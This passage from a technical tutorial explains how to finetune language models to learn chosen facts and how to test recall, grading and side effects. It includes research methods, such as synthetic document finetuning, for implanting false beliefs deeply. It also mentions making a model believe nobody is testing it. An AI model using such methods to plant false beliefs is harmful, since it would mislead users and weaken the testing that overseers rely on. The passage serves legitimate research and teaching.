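# Finetuning language models to memorise chosen facts and controlling which facts they learn

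## What it means to teach a language model a chosen fact

Teaching a language model a chosen fact means training an existing model a little further so that it can state and use one particular claim that it could not state before. The claim may be true, such as last month's election result or a company's new refund policy, or it may be invented. Invented facts make experiments cleaner because no model can have read them elsewhere. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Zorvathine, an invented metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. If a model answers questions about Zorvathine correctly without being given the answer in its prompt, it must have learned the answer from the training, unless it made a lucky guess.

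### How a model learns from text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues point out in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (2020) that each fact is spread over many weights, each of which can affect many facts.

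Pretraining gives the weights their values. The developer starts from random numbers, feeds the model an enormous body of text, and keeps adjusting the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity to bring down is the loss, which for a text of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Suppose the text is a sentence about Zorvathine and the model has got as far as "melts when". Most of what it has read about metals points to "heated". If it gives "cooled" a probability of 1%, that token adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. At 50% the token would add only 0.7.

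A gradient step is one adjustment of the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased, and the step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After a step on the Zorvathine sentence, "cooled" is slightly more probable after "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when". But it may also be slightly more probable after "Iron is a metal that melts when", because many of the same weights produce both predictions.

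Finetuning uses the same procedure to train a pretrained model further on a small, chosen set of texts. Developers do some finetuning before release to turn a predictor of web text into a model that answers questions, and their customers may then do more for their own purposes. Each time the model is trained on a text that states or assumes the chosen fact counts as one exposure. One exposure is rarely enough for the model to learn the fact. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a single update step on a new fact left the model answering no better than if it had never been trained on the fact.

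### Learning the fact and leaving the rest alone

Anyone who teaches a model a fact wants two things. The model should be able to recall the fact afterwards, and nothing else it knows should change. Zhu and colleagues wrote this down in set notation. Let $F$ be the facts the model holds, $S$ the ones to replace and $M$ the new versions. After training the model should hold

$$F' = (F \setminus S) \cup M$$

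Their example is the marathon world record. A model has learned that Eliud Kipchoge holds it. When another runner breaks it, one answer has to change while the others stay the same. With Zorvathine there is no old answer to replace, so $S$ is empty and $M$ has a single member. The second goal still matters because the new fact conflicts with what the model knows about metals in general. The model should still answer that iron melts when heated. Questions like this test control facts, which are facts that training is not meant to change.

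Changing some facts in a model makes it harder to preserve the others. Zhu and colleagues finetuned one layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, on new versions of 32 facts. Accuracy on those facts reached between 66% and 75%, depending on the layer, but accuracy on the facts they meant to leave unchanged fell from about 29% to under 1%. They preserved much of the old knowledge by limiting how far each weight could move from its starting value.

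BERT is very small by today's standards, but newer models have the same problem. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, twenty invented facts one after another, using the better of their two kinds of training data. Its average score on 100 unrelated questions testing mathematics, general knowledge and the ability to follow a format dropped from 81% to 62%. The second goal is also harder to check, because a dozen questions can cover Zorvathine fairly well, but a test can only sample "everything else".

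### Four senses of knowing a fact

The statement "the model knows that Zorvathine melts when cooled" can mean at least four things, and some of them can be true of a model without the others.

The least demanding form of learning a fact is recitation, in which the model completes the training sentence when given its opening words. The loss trains this directly, so it tends to come first, and it requires only that the model has learned a string of tokens.

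The next test is answering a reworded question, such as "What happens to Zorvathine below −10 °C?" The question must be held out, meaning that it did not appear in the training data. Recall is the share of held-out questions asking for the fact that the model answers correctly without being shown the fact. Some rewordings are much harder than others. Asking which metal melts when cooled reverses the fact, so that the name becomes the answer, and finetuned models can be very bad at this. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) finetuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences about fictional celebrities. For one group, the name always came before the description. They then gave the model each description and scored four possible names. The finetuned model got almost none right, compared with the quarter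 expected from guessing, because it always gave higher scores to other people's names, which had come after a description in training.

A third sense is using the fact in reasoning. For example, a model asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen has to combine the taught fact with one it has already learned (liquid nitrogen is at about −196 °C) and conclude that the vessel would melt. O'Neill and colleagues graded such answers twice. Strict grading accepted only the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted answers that stated the relevant fact but didn't answer the question. When the training data repeated the fact in the same words, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones. When the training data put the fact in many wordings and contexts, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. Much of what counts as knowledge under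 lenient grading is therefore closer to recitation. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) reports a similar weakness in larger models from the Gemini 1.5 family, which could often state a taught fact when asked directly but fail to use it in a problem with several steps.

Last, the model may treat the fact as true when somebody challenges it. If a user objects that metals melt when heated, not when cooled, and asks whether the model is sure, the model can stand by its claim about Zorvathine or concede that no such metal exists. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) include holding up under challenge in belief depth, the degree to which a taught fact behaves like knowledge from pretraining. A model that reasons with a taught fact may still not defend it. The same paper describes a model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an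 inverse square law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when shown a text that stated the law and asked to find what was wrong with it, the model could identify the law as false.

Words like "believe" are shorthand here for how a model behaves. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, explicitly define belief as behaving as if the model believed, and tests of behaviour can establish little more than that.

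### Weights, prompt or database

Finetuning is one way to get a correct answer about Zorvathine, but often not the best one. The simplest alternative is to put the fact in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. This leaves the weights unchanged, so somebody has to supply the fact again next time. That becomes unwieldy with thousands of facts, so developers keep them in a database and use a search program to fetch the relevant ones, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) built a typical version in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. They cut Wikipedia text into overlapping chunks, searched for the twenty closest in meaning to the question, ranked those with a second model, and put the best four in the prompt.

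OpenAI's developer guide *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* compares a finetuned model to a student who takes an exam after six months of classes, and a model with the facts in its prompt to a student who brings the textbook to the exam.

If all one wants is right answers, the textbook is hard to beat. The original model of O'Neill and colleagues got 4% of questions about the invented facts right under lenient grading, and 91% once the fact was in the prompt. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* compared the two routes on the same 100 facts and got 80% correct from the prompt against 30% from the weights. Yang and colleagues tested three models of about seven billion weights each on four-option questions about events of 2024, which the models had not met in pretraining:

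| Method | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| No help | 28% to 33% |
| Finetuning on the plain text | 32% to 39% |
| Retrieval | 65% to 75% |
| Finetuning on multiple-choice questions about the events | 81% to 88% |

Neither finetuning row is strong evidence. The plain-text runs used a learning rate one twentieth of the one O'Neill and colleagues chose for a similar form of finetuning, so they probably taught the models less than they could have. Training on multiple-choice questions teaches the test format along with the facts, a confound that Yang and colleagues themselves warn about.

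Part of the prompt's advantage depends on what is in the training data. When Lampinen and colleagues put their whole set of celebrity sentences in the prompt, the model correctly answered nearly all the reversed questions it had failed after finetuning. But they also had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training texts, and added these to the finetuning data. Finetuning on the expanded data scored about as well as the prompt on the reversed questions and better on several of their other tests.

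Retrieval has drawbacks too. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) observes that it shifts the reliability problem from the model to the search. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model will quote it. Prompts also cost money by the token. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), two small models with new facts written into their weights answered 82% and 90% of questions from a 75-token prompt, while the retrieval systems needed between 90 and 827 tokens. Combining the two methods raised the share answered to between 98% and 99%.

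Facts that change often, private documents, and information for answers that should cite a source belong in the prompt or a database. Retrieval is already the default for companies that want answers about their own documents. OpenAI's guide *Model optimization* tells developers to put private or up-to-the-minute information in the prompt, and the company is closing its finetuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, it shut out new customers on 7 May 2026 and those who had not recently used a finetuned model on 2 July, and the rest will lose the ability to start new training runs on 6 January 2027. People can still finetune models whose weights are free to download, such as Qwen and Llama, and most of the recent experiments use such models.

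Finetuning makes more sense than prompting when the model needs the same facts in every conversation and repeating them in a prompt would be expensive. It also suits experiments in which the model must treat the fact as its own knowledge, which prompting achieves poorly. Sutradhar and Roger gave an ordinary Qwen3-8B false facts in its prompt and found that when it went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as the source. Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models readily used false facts in ordinary tasks but often dropped them when a second model argued against them. This weakness matters to safety researchers, who may want to know how a model acts when it is convinced of something, such as that nobody is testing it.

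### How the aim arose

The work goes back to 2020, when Kassner, Krojer and Schütze, in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained small BERT models from scratch on invented facts, so that they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. The models memorised frequent facts but not rare ones, and memorised facts that fitted a pattern more easily than exceptions. At the end of that year, Zhu and colleagues took up the question in models that had already been pretrained. Finetuning then gained a poor reputation as a way to teach facts, with some justification. As late as 2025, Zhao and colleagues finetuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about recent events, and it answered 11% of questions correctly. Training on question-and-answer pairs worked far better than training on articles. Later that year, Slocum and colleagues got models to maintain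 false facts when challenged by using synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on many model-written documents that treat the fact as true. SDF needs a new training run for every new set of facts. In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by finetuning one model, on documents about some ten thousand false facts, to accept whatever fact appears in a marked part of its prompt. On simple questions about facts outside its training data, the share of answers that used the fact without naming the prompt as its source rose from 9% to 86%. When challenged, however, the model still abandoned the fact more often than models finetuned on that fact alone.

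## Choosing the facts and setting the recall test

Before training starts, somebody has to write down exactly what the model should learn and decide how to test whether it has learned it. The choice of test can matter as much as the training, even in a case that looks as simple as Zorvathine, because a finetuned model may reliably recognise a new fact but be unable to state it.

### Writing the fact down

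O'Neill and colleagues wrote each fact as one declarative sentence. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, reduced theirs further, to a subject, a relation and an object. For example, (Hoibalbali, CureOfDisease, Blue Striped Axzazari) stands for the claim that an invented drug cures an invented disease. Short targets like these are easy to test. "Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C" gives a substance, a direction and a temperature, and a grader can check an answer for each. "Zorvathine behaves strangely in the cold" would be hard to grade because it doesn't specify the behaviour.

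A single sentence leaves many related questions open, such as whether a year on Earth still lasts 365 days if gravity follows an inverse cube law. To settle such questions in advance, Slocum and colleagues wrote a "universe context" for each fact, a description several paragraphs long of a world where the fact holds, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. The extra detail also makes an unlikely claim more believable. But it gives the model several claims to learn instead of one. Their false fact about cakes includes an oven at 450 °F, frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, and a model could learn the temperature without the butter. Anyone who uses a universe context should therefore list its claims and test each one separately. A single sentence is easier to use in an experiment that counts exposures.

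### Invented facts and altered ones

The fact can be about something that doesn't exist, or it can change a detail about something that does. Nobody can say how often a real fact occurs in a model's pretraining data, so it is hard to tell how much of a right answer comes from the finetuning. Invented facts avoid this problem.

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this purpose. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent 100 events and expand each into a sheet of names, places and dates. From each sheet, GPT-4o wrote fifteen documents in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blogs, and then five questions about each document. It then tried to answer all 7,500 questions twice, once with the document and once without. The researchers removed duplicates and every question that GPT-4o could answer without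 the document. This eliminated well over half the questions, leaving 3,036.

Even the filtered questions did not isolate the learning of facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on documents about two thirds of the events and tested it with four-option questions. Accuracy rose from 31.9% to 45.3% on those events and from 30.5% to 43.4% on the remaining events, which the model had not been trained on. The two gains differed by only half a point, so almost all of the improvement came from something other than the particular facts, probably from learning what answers in this dataset look like. A test of only the trained events would have made the whole 13-point gain look like learned facts.

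The remedy is to leave some invented facts of the same kind out of training and test the model on them too. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026) uses 50 taught facts and 50 untaught ones, and the two sets share no subjects.

Tests with invented facts also don't measure whether training can replace an old answer. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) scores the learning of new facts and the overwriting of old ones separately. For overwriting, it samples several answers to each question and counts a failure if the old fact appears in any of them. This precaution is sensible, because when Davidson and colleagues taught models a fact and then changed it, the models gave the new answer to an open question but often answered yes to both versions when asked whether each was correct. A test of an altered fact should therefore check that the model rejects the old version as well as producing the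 new one. Zorvathine falls between an invented fact and an altered one, because the metal is new but the claim about it contradicts the model's training data about metals in general.

### How plausible the fact is

Some false facts are much harder to teach than others. Slocum and colleagues sorted theirs into four classes:

| Class | Example | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it, because the pretraining data ends earlier |
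| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Enough technical knowledge to find the error on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history that plainly rules it out |

The main experiments used 24 facts, nine egregious and five in each of the other classes. The boundaries between classes are rough. For instance, the egregious class includes both the cake recipe and the claim that the Berlin Wall was a Western hoax.

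For a more exact measure, Slocum and colleagues gave the model questions with one true and one false answer before training, and recorded the log-probability of the false one. This predicted fairly well how successful the training would be, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most of their tests. Asking the model to rate the fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well.

A high score after finetuning is weaker evidence that the model learned facts from after the cutoff than that it learned the others. For the post-cutoff facts, the researchers picked surprising real events and taught the model that they did not happen. The model already leaned towards the false version before finetuning, since surprising things usually don't happen.

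### The floor, the ceiling and the questions

A recall score of 60% is hard to interpret without a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the untrained model's score on the same questions, and the ceiling is its score with the fact in its prompt. For O'Neill and colleagues, these were the 4% and 91% mentioned earlier, both under lenient grading. The 4% is what the model can get by guessing. The 9% it still misses with the fact in its prompt are questions that are unclear, too hard for the model or wrongly graded, so more training on the fact is unlikely to help with them. A finetuned model that scored 60% on this test would have covered (60 − 4)/(91 − 4), or about 64%, of the distance from floor to ceiling.

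Before training, models tend to score low on obscure or invented facts. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) tested six untrained models on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. They scored between 3.8% and 6.0%, and the larger models did no better than the small ones. In the runs that taught one fact at a time, the experimenters also discarded any fact the model already got right, a rule worth copying.

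O'Neill and colleagues asked five types of question about each fact:

| Type | What the question about Zorvathine asks | What a correct answer says |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How the metal changes phase | It turns liquid at temperatures under −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What becomes of it in that kind of cold | It melts |
| Application | How to turn a solid piece into liquid | Chill it to under −10 °C |
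| Composition | Whether a vessel made of it could hold liquid nitrogen and keep its shape | No, because the nitrogen is cold enough to melt the vessel |
| Counterfactual | How its response to cooling differs from that of other metals | It melts |

The first two types ask for the fact itself, so both count towards recall as defined earlier. The other three test whether the model can use the fact. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training examples and the questions in separate calls, so a test question is less likely to copy a training example.

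The counterfactual question includes the phrase "unlike an ordinary metal", which gives away much of the answer, so a model that was never trained on Zorvathine might guess the rest. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) calls questions overspecified when they follow the wording of the claim so closely that a model can agree with it without having learned it. Its method accepts a claim as known only if the model gives supporting answers to at least two different questions. Running the test on the untrained model will also expose many overspecified questions, because the model will get them right.

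### Strict and lenient grading

An answer to the vessel question that only repeats Zorvathine's melting point passes lenient grading but fails strict grading. O'Neill and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the accuracy gap:

$$\text{accuracy gap} = \text{lenient accuracy} - \text{strict accuracy}$$

They base their main claims on the strict score. The floor and ceiling then have to be scored strictly too, because comparing a strict score with a lenient ceiling makes the training look worse than it was.

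Graders also need a rule for answers that are neither right nor wrong. Slocum and colleagues had a model judge whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and dropped the ambiguous cases. This can inflate a score. If 60 of 100 answers are ambiguous and 30 of the other 40 fit the false fact, the score is 75%, although the model expressed that fact only 30 times. Refusals cause the same problem. On open questions about events after its cutoff, the model declined to answer about 50% of the time before finetuning and 20% after, so the two scores are computed from different sets of answers. It is safer to report the share of dropped answers next to the score.

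### Multiple choice, free answers and log-probability

Multiple choice is easy to grade but tends to overstate what the model knows. With four options, guessing scores 25%, and poorly chosen wrong options raise that further. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small model pick each question's wrong options from the answers to other questions, and "Western and Eastern" appeared as an option in almost a third of the questions, including some that asked for a person's name. This probably helps to explain why Llama-3.1-8B scored about 31% before it was trained on anything about the events. The problem extends beyond invented facts to popular benchmarks, where *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often answer questions from the options alone.

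Even with better options, the main difficulty would be that recognising a fact is easier than producing it. Davidson and colleagues taught 150 invented facts to eight models from four families. The models consistently learned to judge whether a statement of the fact was correct before they could give the answer themselves. For part of the training, they judged statements well above chance but almost never produced the answer. Yes-or-no questions need a further precaution, because a model that always says yes will accept every true statement. Davidson and colleagues also asked about false versions and gave true and false statements equal weight.

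Free answers come closest to what a user would see, but they are hard to grade by string matching. A program that requires an exact match will fail a correct answer that has extra words. One that looks for a phrase anywhere in the answer will pass "Zorvathine does not melt when cooled" because it contains "melt when cooled". *Answer Matching* recommends giving a second model the reference answer and asking whether the free answer agrees with it. The second model's verdicts agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. Judges without the reference answer did poorly, and they would fail on invented facts because the right answer contradicts what they have read about metals.

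The log-probability measure uses the probabilities a model assigns to text, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares the probabilities of two sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether the name of the English town of Oldham comes from Old Norse "Aldehulme" or "Aldenhume". This can detect learning too faint to change what the model writes. It also removes the randomness of sampling a single answer. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with evenly spread question difficulty, in which scoring the probability of the correct token instead of a sampled answer cuts the variance by two thirds.

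A model can assign a high probability to a sentence it never produces. O'Neill and colleagues found that, after later training, their model failed every held-out question on some facts but kept about 69% of the original rise in log-probability. Training loss is an even worse guide. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on the bare fact sheets until the loss was close to zero, and these models improved least on the questions. Whether a fact counts as learned should therefore be judged by the model's free answers, with log-probability as a useful second measure for tracking gradual changes.

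### Setting a recall threshold

The recall threshold is the score at which a fact counts as learned. The experimenter should fix it before training, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whatever score the model reached. The threshold also has to be no higher than the ceiling, which is the score the same model gets with the fact in its prompt. If the ceiling is 91%, a threshold of 95% is of little use.

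Suppose the threshold is 80% and the model answers 90 of 100 held-out questions correctly. Another 100 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score, so the result needs an interval. A good choice for percentages is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share of correct answers, $n$ the number of questions and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.9$ and $n = 100$ it runs from about 83% to 94%. The model has passed the threshold of 80% with some room to spare. Had the threshold been 90%, the same result would have left the matter open, and it would have taken 96 correct answers to put the whole interval above it.

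The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable on small tests. If a model answers 10 out of 10 questions correctly, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's gives 72% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the familiar formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

### Why the facts are the sample

Both formulas assume that the questions are independent, and questions about the same fact are not. A model that has learned how Zorvathine melts will probably get most of the five questions about it right, and a model that hasn't will probably miss most of them. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as

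$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(\bar n - 1)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of questions per fact, and $\rho$ measures how strongly the results for questions about the same fact are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would carry the same information.

Suppose the 100 questions in the earlier example, 90 of them answered correctly, cover 20 facts with five questions each. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the test is as informative as about 33 independent questions. The interval widens to roughly 75% to 96%, and its lower end no longer clears the 80% threshold. With 50 facts and two questions each, the interval would be about 80% to 95%. Adding questions about new facts therefore narrows the interval more than adding questions about the same facts.

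Miller found that allowing for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

Since nobody knows $\rho$ in advance, the usual method is a bootstrap over facts. With 20 facts, each draw picks 20 at random, allowing repeats, and includes all the questions about each one. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the recall scores from thousands of draws. O'Neill and colleagues used 20,000 draws, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that resamples whole groups in the same way. Resampling single questions would wrongly treat questions about the same fact as independent. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a common minimum for standard errors that allow for grouping, so even a bootstrap interval based on 20 facts is probably somewhat too narrow.

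An experimenter usually wants to know whether the same training would work for other facts, but a hundred questions about Zorvathine alone can only establish whether the model has learned about Zorvathine.

### Control facts at three distances

The last part of the test uses control facts, which should stay the same after finetuning. They are most useful at several distances from the target. The nearest controls keep the question and change the subject, for example by asking what happens to iron below −10 °C. Davidson and colleagues did something similar with models that had learned invented cures, asking them about the cures for real diseases. Controls at a middle distance are other facts from the same field, such as which metal is liquid at room temperature. The farthest controls are unrelated to the target. For these, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used TriviaQA, a collection of general knowledge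 questions, and O'Neill and colleagues used the 100 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and format mentioned earlier.

Far controls alone are not enough, because a model that wrongly concluded that all metals melt in the cold might still do arithmetic as well as before. The LessWrong post *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a model with three billion parameters that changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with eight billion parameters preserved them more reliably, but it did not always extend the new fact to related beliefs that should have changed. The experimenter has to decide before training which beliefs should change and which should not. For example, if a model learns that gravity follows an inverse cube law, its answers about planetary orbits should change, so a question about orbits cannot serve as a control.

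A control fact must also be something the model knew beforehand. The untaught facts in *Writability and the Pathway* show how often a model guesses right, but they can't measure forgetting, because the model never knew them. Suitable facts can be found by asking the model many questions about real facts before training and keeping the ones it gets right. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses, so the score will drop a little on a second attempt even if training did no harm. Sampling several answers to each question reduces this effect. A comparison run also helps. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained one model on ordinary web text alone, with the same settings, to see which changes occurred without the invented facts.

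Detecting a small drop in accuracy takes many questions. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 90% requires about 430 questions before training and another 430 after. Asking the same questions both times usually lowers that number, because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out.

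## Writing the training examples

The training data for a fact can be the sentence that defines it, repeated. This takes no work and is enough if the model only has to recite the sentence. A model that should answer questions about Zorvathine, or take its melting point into account when nobody mentions it, also needs other kinds of text. The table lists them from least to most work.

| Kind of text | Example for Zorvathine | What it adds |
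|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C", again and again | Nothing beyond the sentence itself |
| Paraphrase | "Once the temperature drops under −10 °C, solid Zorvathine turns to liquid" | The same claim after different words |
| Question and answer | What state is Zorvathine in at −15 °C? Liquid. | Practice in producing the answer when asked |
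| Stated consequence | "The Zorvathine spoon she left in the freezer was a puddle by morning" | A result that follows from the fact |
| Document | A memo telling warehouse staff to replace the Zorvathine shelf brackets before the cold room goes down to −18 °C | The fact as background to some other business |

Another language model can write all of these, so most of the effort goes into instructing it and checking what it produces. One check is that the training texts don't give away answers to the test questions. Whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen is a held-out question, so the training texts should not mention liquid nitrogen. Otherwise the question would test whether the finetuned model remembers a stated conclusion instead of whether it can reach one itself.

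### Why one wording is not enough

The loss depends on how well the model predicts the next token, and not on which of the earlier words it uses to do so. Write $a$ for the answer and $c_1, \ldots, c_k$ for the words that come before it in $k$ training texts. Training lowers

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(a \mid c_i)$$

If the training examples repeat one statement, every $c_i$ is the same. The model can then predict "cooled" with equally low loss from the name Zorvathine, from the phrase "a metal that melts when", or from the exact string of words. Only the first helps it answer a reworded question, and the second would make it answer wrongly about iron. If the wordings differ, a shortcut based on one wording fails on the others. All the wordings share the name, so linking the answer to the name becomes the easiest way to reduce the total loss.

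The best-known evidence for this comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, who trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences in a fixed order, giving the birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Next they finetuned the models on questions about half of the people and asked the same questions about the other half. With one biography per person, the models reproduced the biographies almost perfectly but could answer hardly any of the questions. A larger model that went through the biographies 1,350 times had the same problem. Varying the biographies solved it:

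| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

Shuffling helped more than rewording, and Allen-Zhu and Li found out why by training simple classifiers to read each attribute from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. When the model had been trained on single biographies, the classifier for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had learned which company follows a particular sequence of date, city and university, and a question that gives only the person's name doesn't contain that sequence. The birth date, which always came straight after the name, was the only attribute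 with a respectable score, 33%. When the model had been trained on five shuffled wordings, the classifiers could read all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them.

These models were tiny and trained only on biographies, so the percentages don't apply to finetuning a modern model. The explanation has better support. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) derives a similar account from theory and checks it on two small pretrained models. Models pay most attention to the tokens that occur with few different answers, and varied wording pushes them to predict from the subject.

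Another way to add some variety requires no writing. *KItCAT* (2026) randomly corrupts some input tokens during training but leaves the tokens to predict unchanged, so the model cannot rely on the exact words. This method can be combined with paraphrases.

### The reversal curse

Paraphrases do not help with a question that runs in the opposite direction, unless some of them run in that direction too. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, finetuned GPT-3 on short sentences about invented celebrities. In one group the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", and in another the description came first. Each group had 30 facts in 30 wordings each. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results on held-out prompts:

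| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given the description, the model assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Wording each fact 30 ways made no difference because every version kept the name and description in the same order. A third group of celebrities appeared in both orders to help the model learn the general pattern, but it did not. The effect also seemed to apply to knowledge from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

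When a model is trained on "Zorvathine is the metal that melts when cooled", minimising the loss raises the probability of the description given the name. This doesn't teach the model to produce the name from the description, because the name comes first.

Writing the fact in both orders is the obvious remedy, and it explains why the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues added to their training data worked. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this mechanically by training models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact.

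A stranger remedy comes from Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. To facts in one direction, such as "Alice's husband is Bob", they added sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no information, yet a model with one billion parameters then got 50% of the reversed questions right, compared with almost none before. Ma and colleagues prove that the trick works in a one-layer model that keeps its knowledge in a single matrix. Gradient descent pushes such a model towards the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) that still fits the data. A much simplified version for one couple shows the idea. Let the columns stand for questions about Alice and Bob, and the rows for the answers "Alice" and "Bob":

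$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The lower left entry represents the fact in the training data, the diagonal comes from the identity sentences, and $x$ represents the reversed fact, which the data don't specify. The singular values add up to about 2.24 if $x$ is 0 and to 2 if $x$ is 1, so the simplest matrix includes the reversed fact. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal is 0 and the sum is smallest when $x$ is 0, so the model doesn't learn the reversed fact.

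*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several training methods that reduce the reversal curse. All of them needed a training signal that made the model predict the name, and the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact they could read in either direction. The identity sentences fit this finding, since they also end with the name. For a chosen fact, it is simpler and safer to include some sentences like "The metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C is Zorvathine".

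### Words that merely occur together

Even a correct answer to a direct question may rest on very little. If "Zorvathine", "melts" and "cooled" keep turning up together, a model can learn that they belong together without learning how they are related. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, devised a test for this. They taught models the capitals of invented countries and compared two ratios, where $h$ is the country, $r$ the relation "capital city", $t$ the right city and $t'$ another city:

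$$\text{comparison ratio} = \frac{p(t \mid r, h)}{p(t' \mid r, h)} \qquad \text{negation ratio} = \frac{p(t \mid r, h)}{p(t \mid \neg r, h)}$$

A model that knows the fact should score high on both ratios. It should prefer the right city to the wrong one and give the right city a much lower probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not". Models finetuned on plain statements scored well on the first ratio and badly on the second, even though the training data gave each fact in ten wordings. All ten put the country, the relation and the city side by side, so word association was enough to predict the city.

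Zhang and colleagues then wrote texts in which it was not enough. For Zorvathine, such a text might colour iron red, Zorvathine green and copper blue, and then state that the metal that melts when cooled is green. The reader has to work out which metal that is. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the two kinds of text gave the same score on direct questions but very different scores on others:

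| Test | Plain statements | Indirect texts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Question that combines two taught facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Models can usually recognise a fact before they can produce it, but here they could produce it first. A model that relies on word association can continue a familiar phrase, but word association probably helps less when the model has to compare several cities of the same kind.

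The experiment shows that ten paraphrases can be less varied than they look, though its dataset had only 20 pairs of facts. A training set shouldn't consist entirely of colour puzzles, but some of the texts should use the fact as a step towards something else, as the warehouse memo does.

### Twenty-four varied examples against one repeated statement

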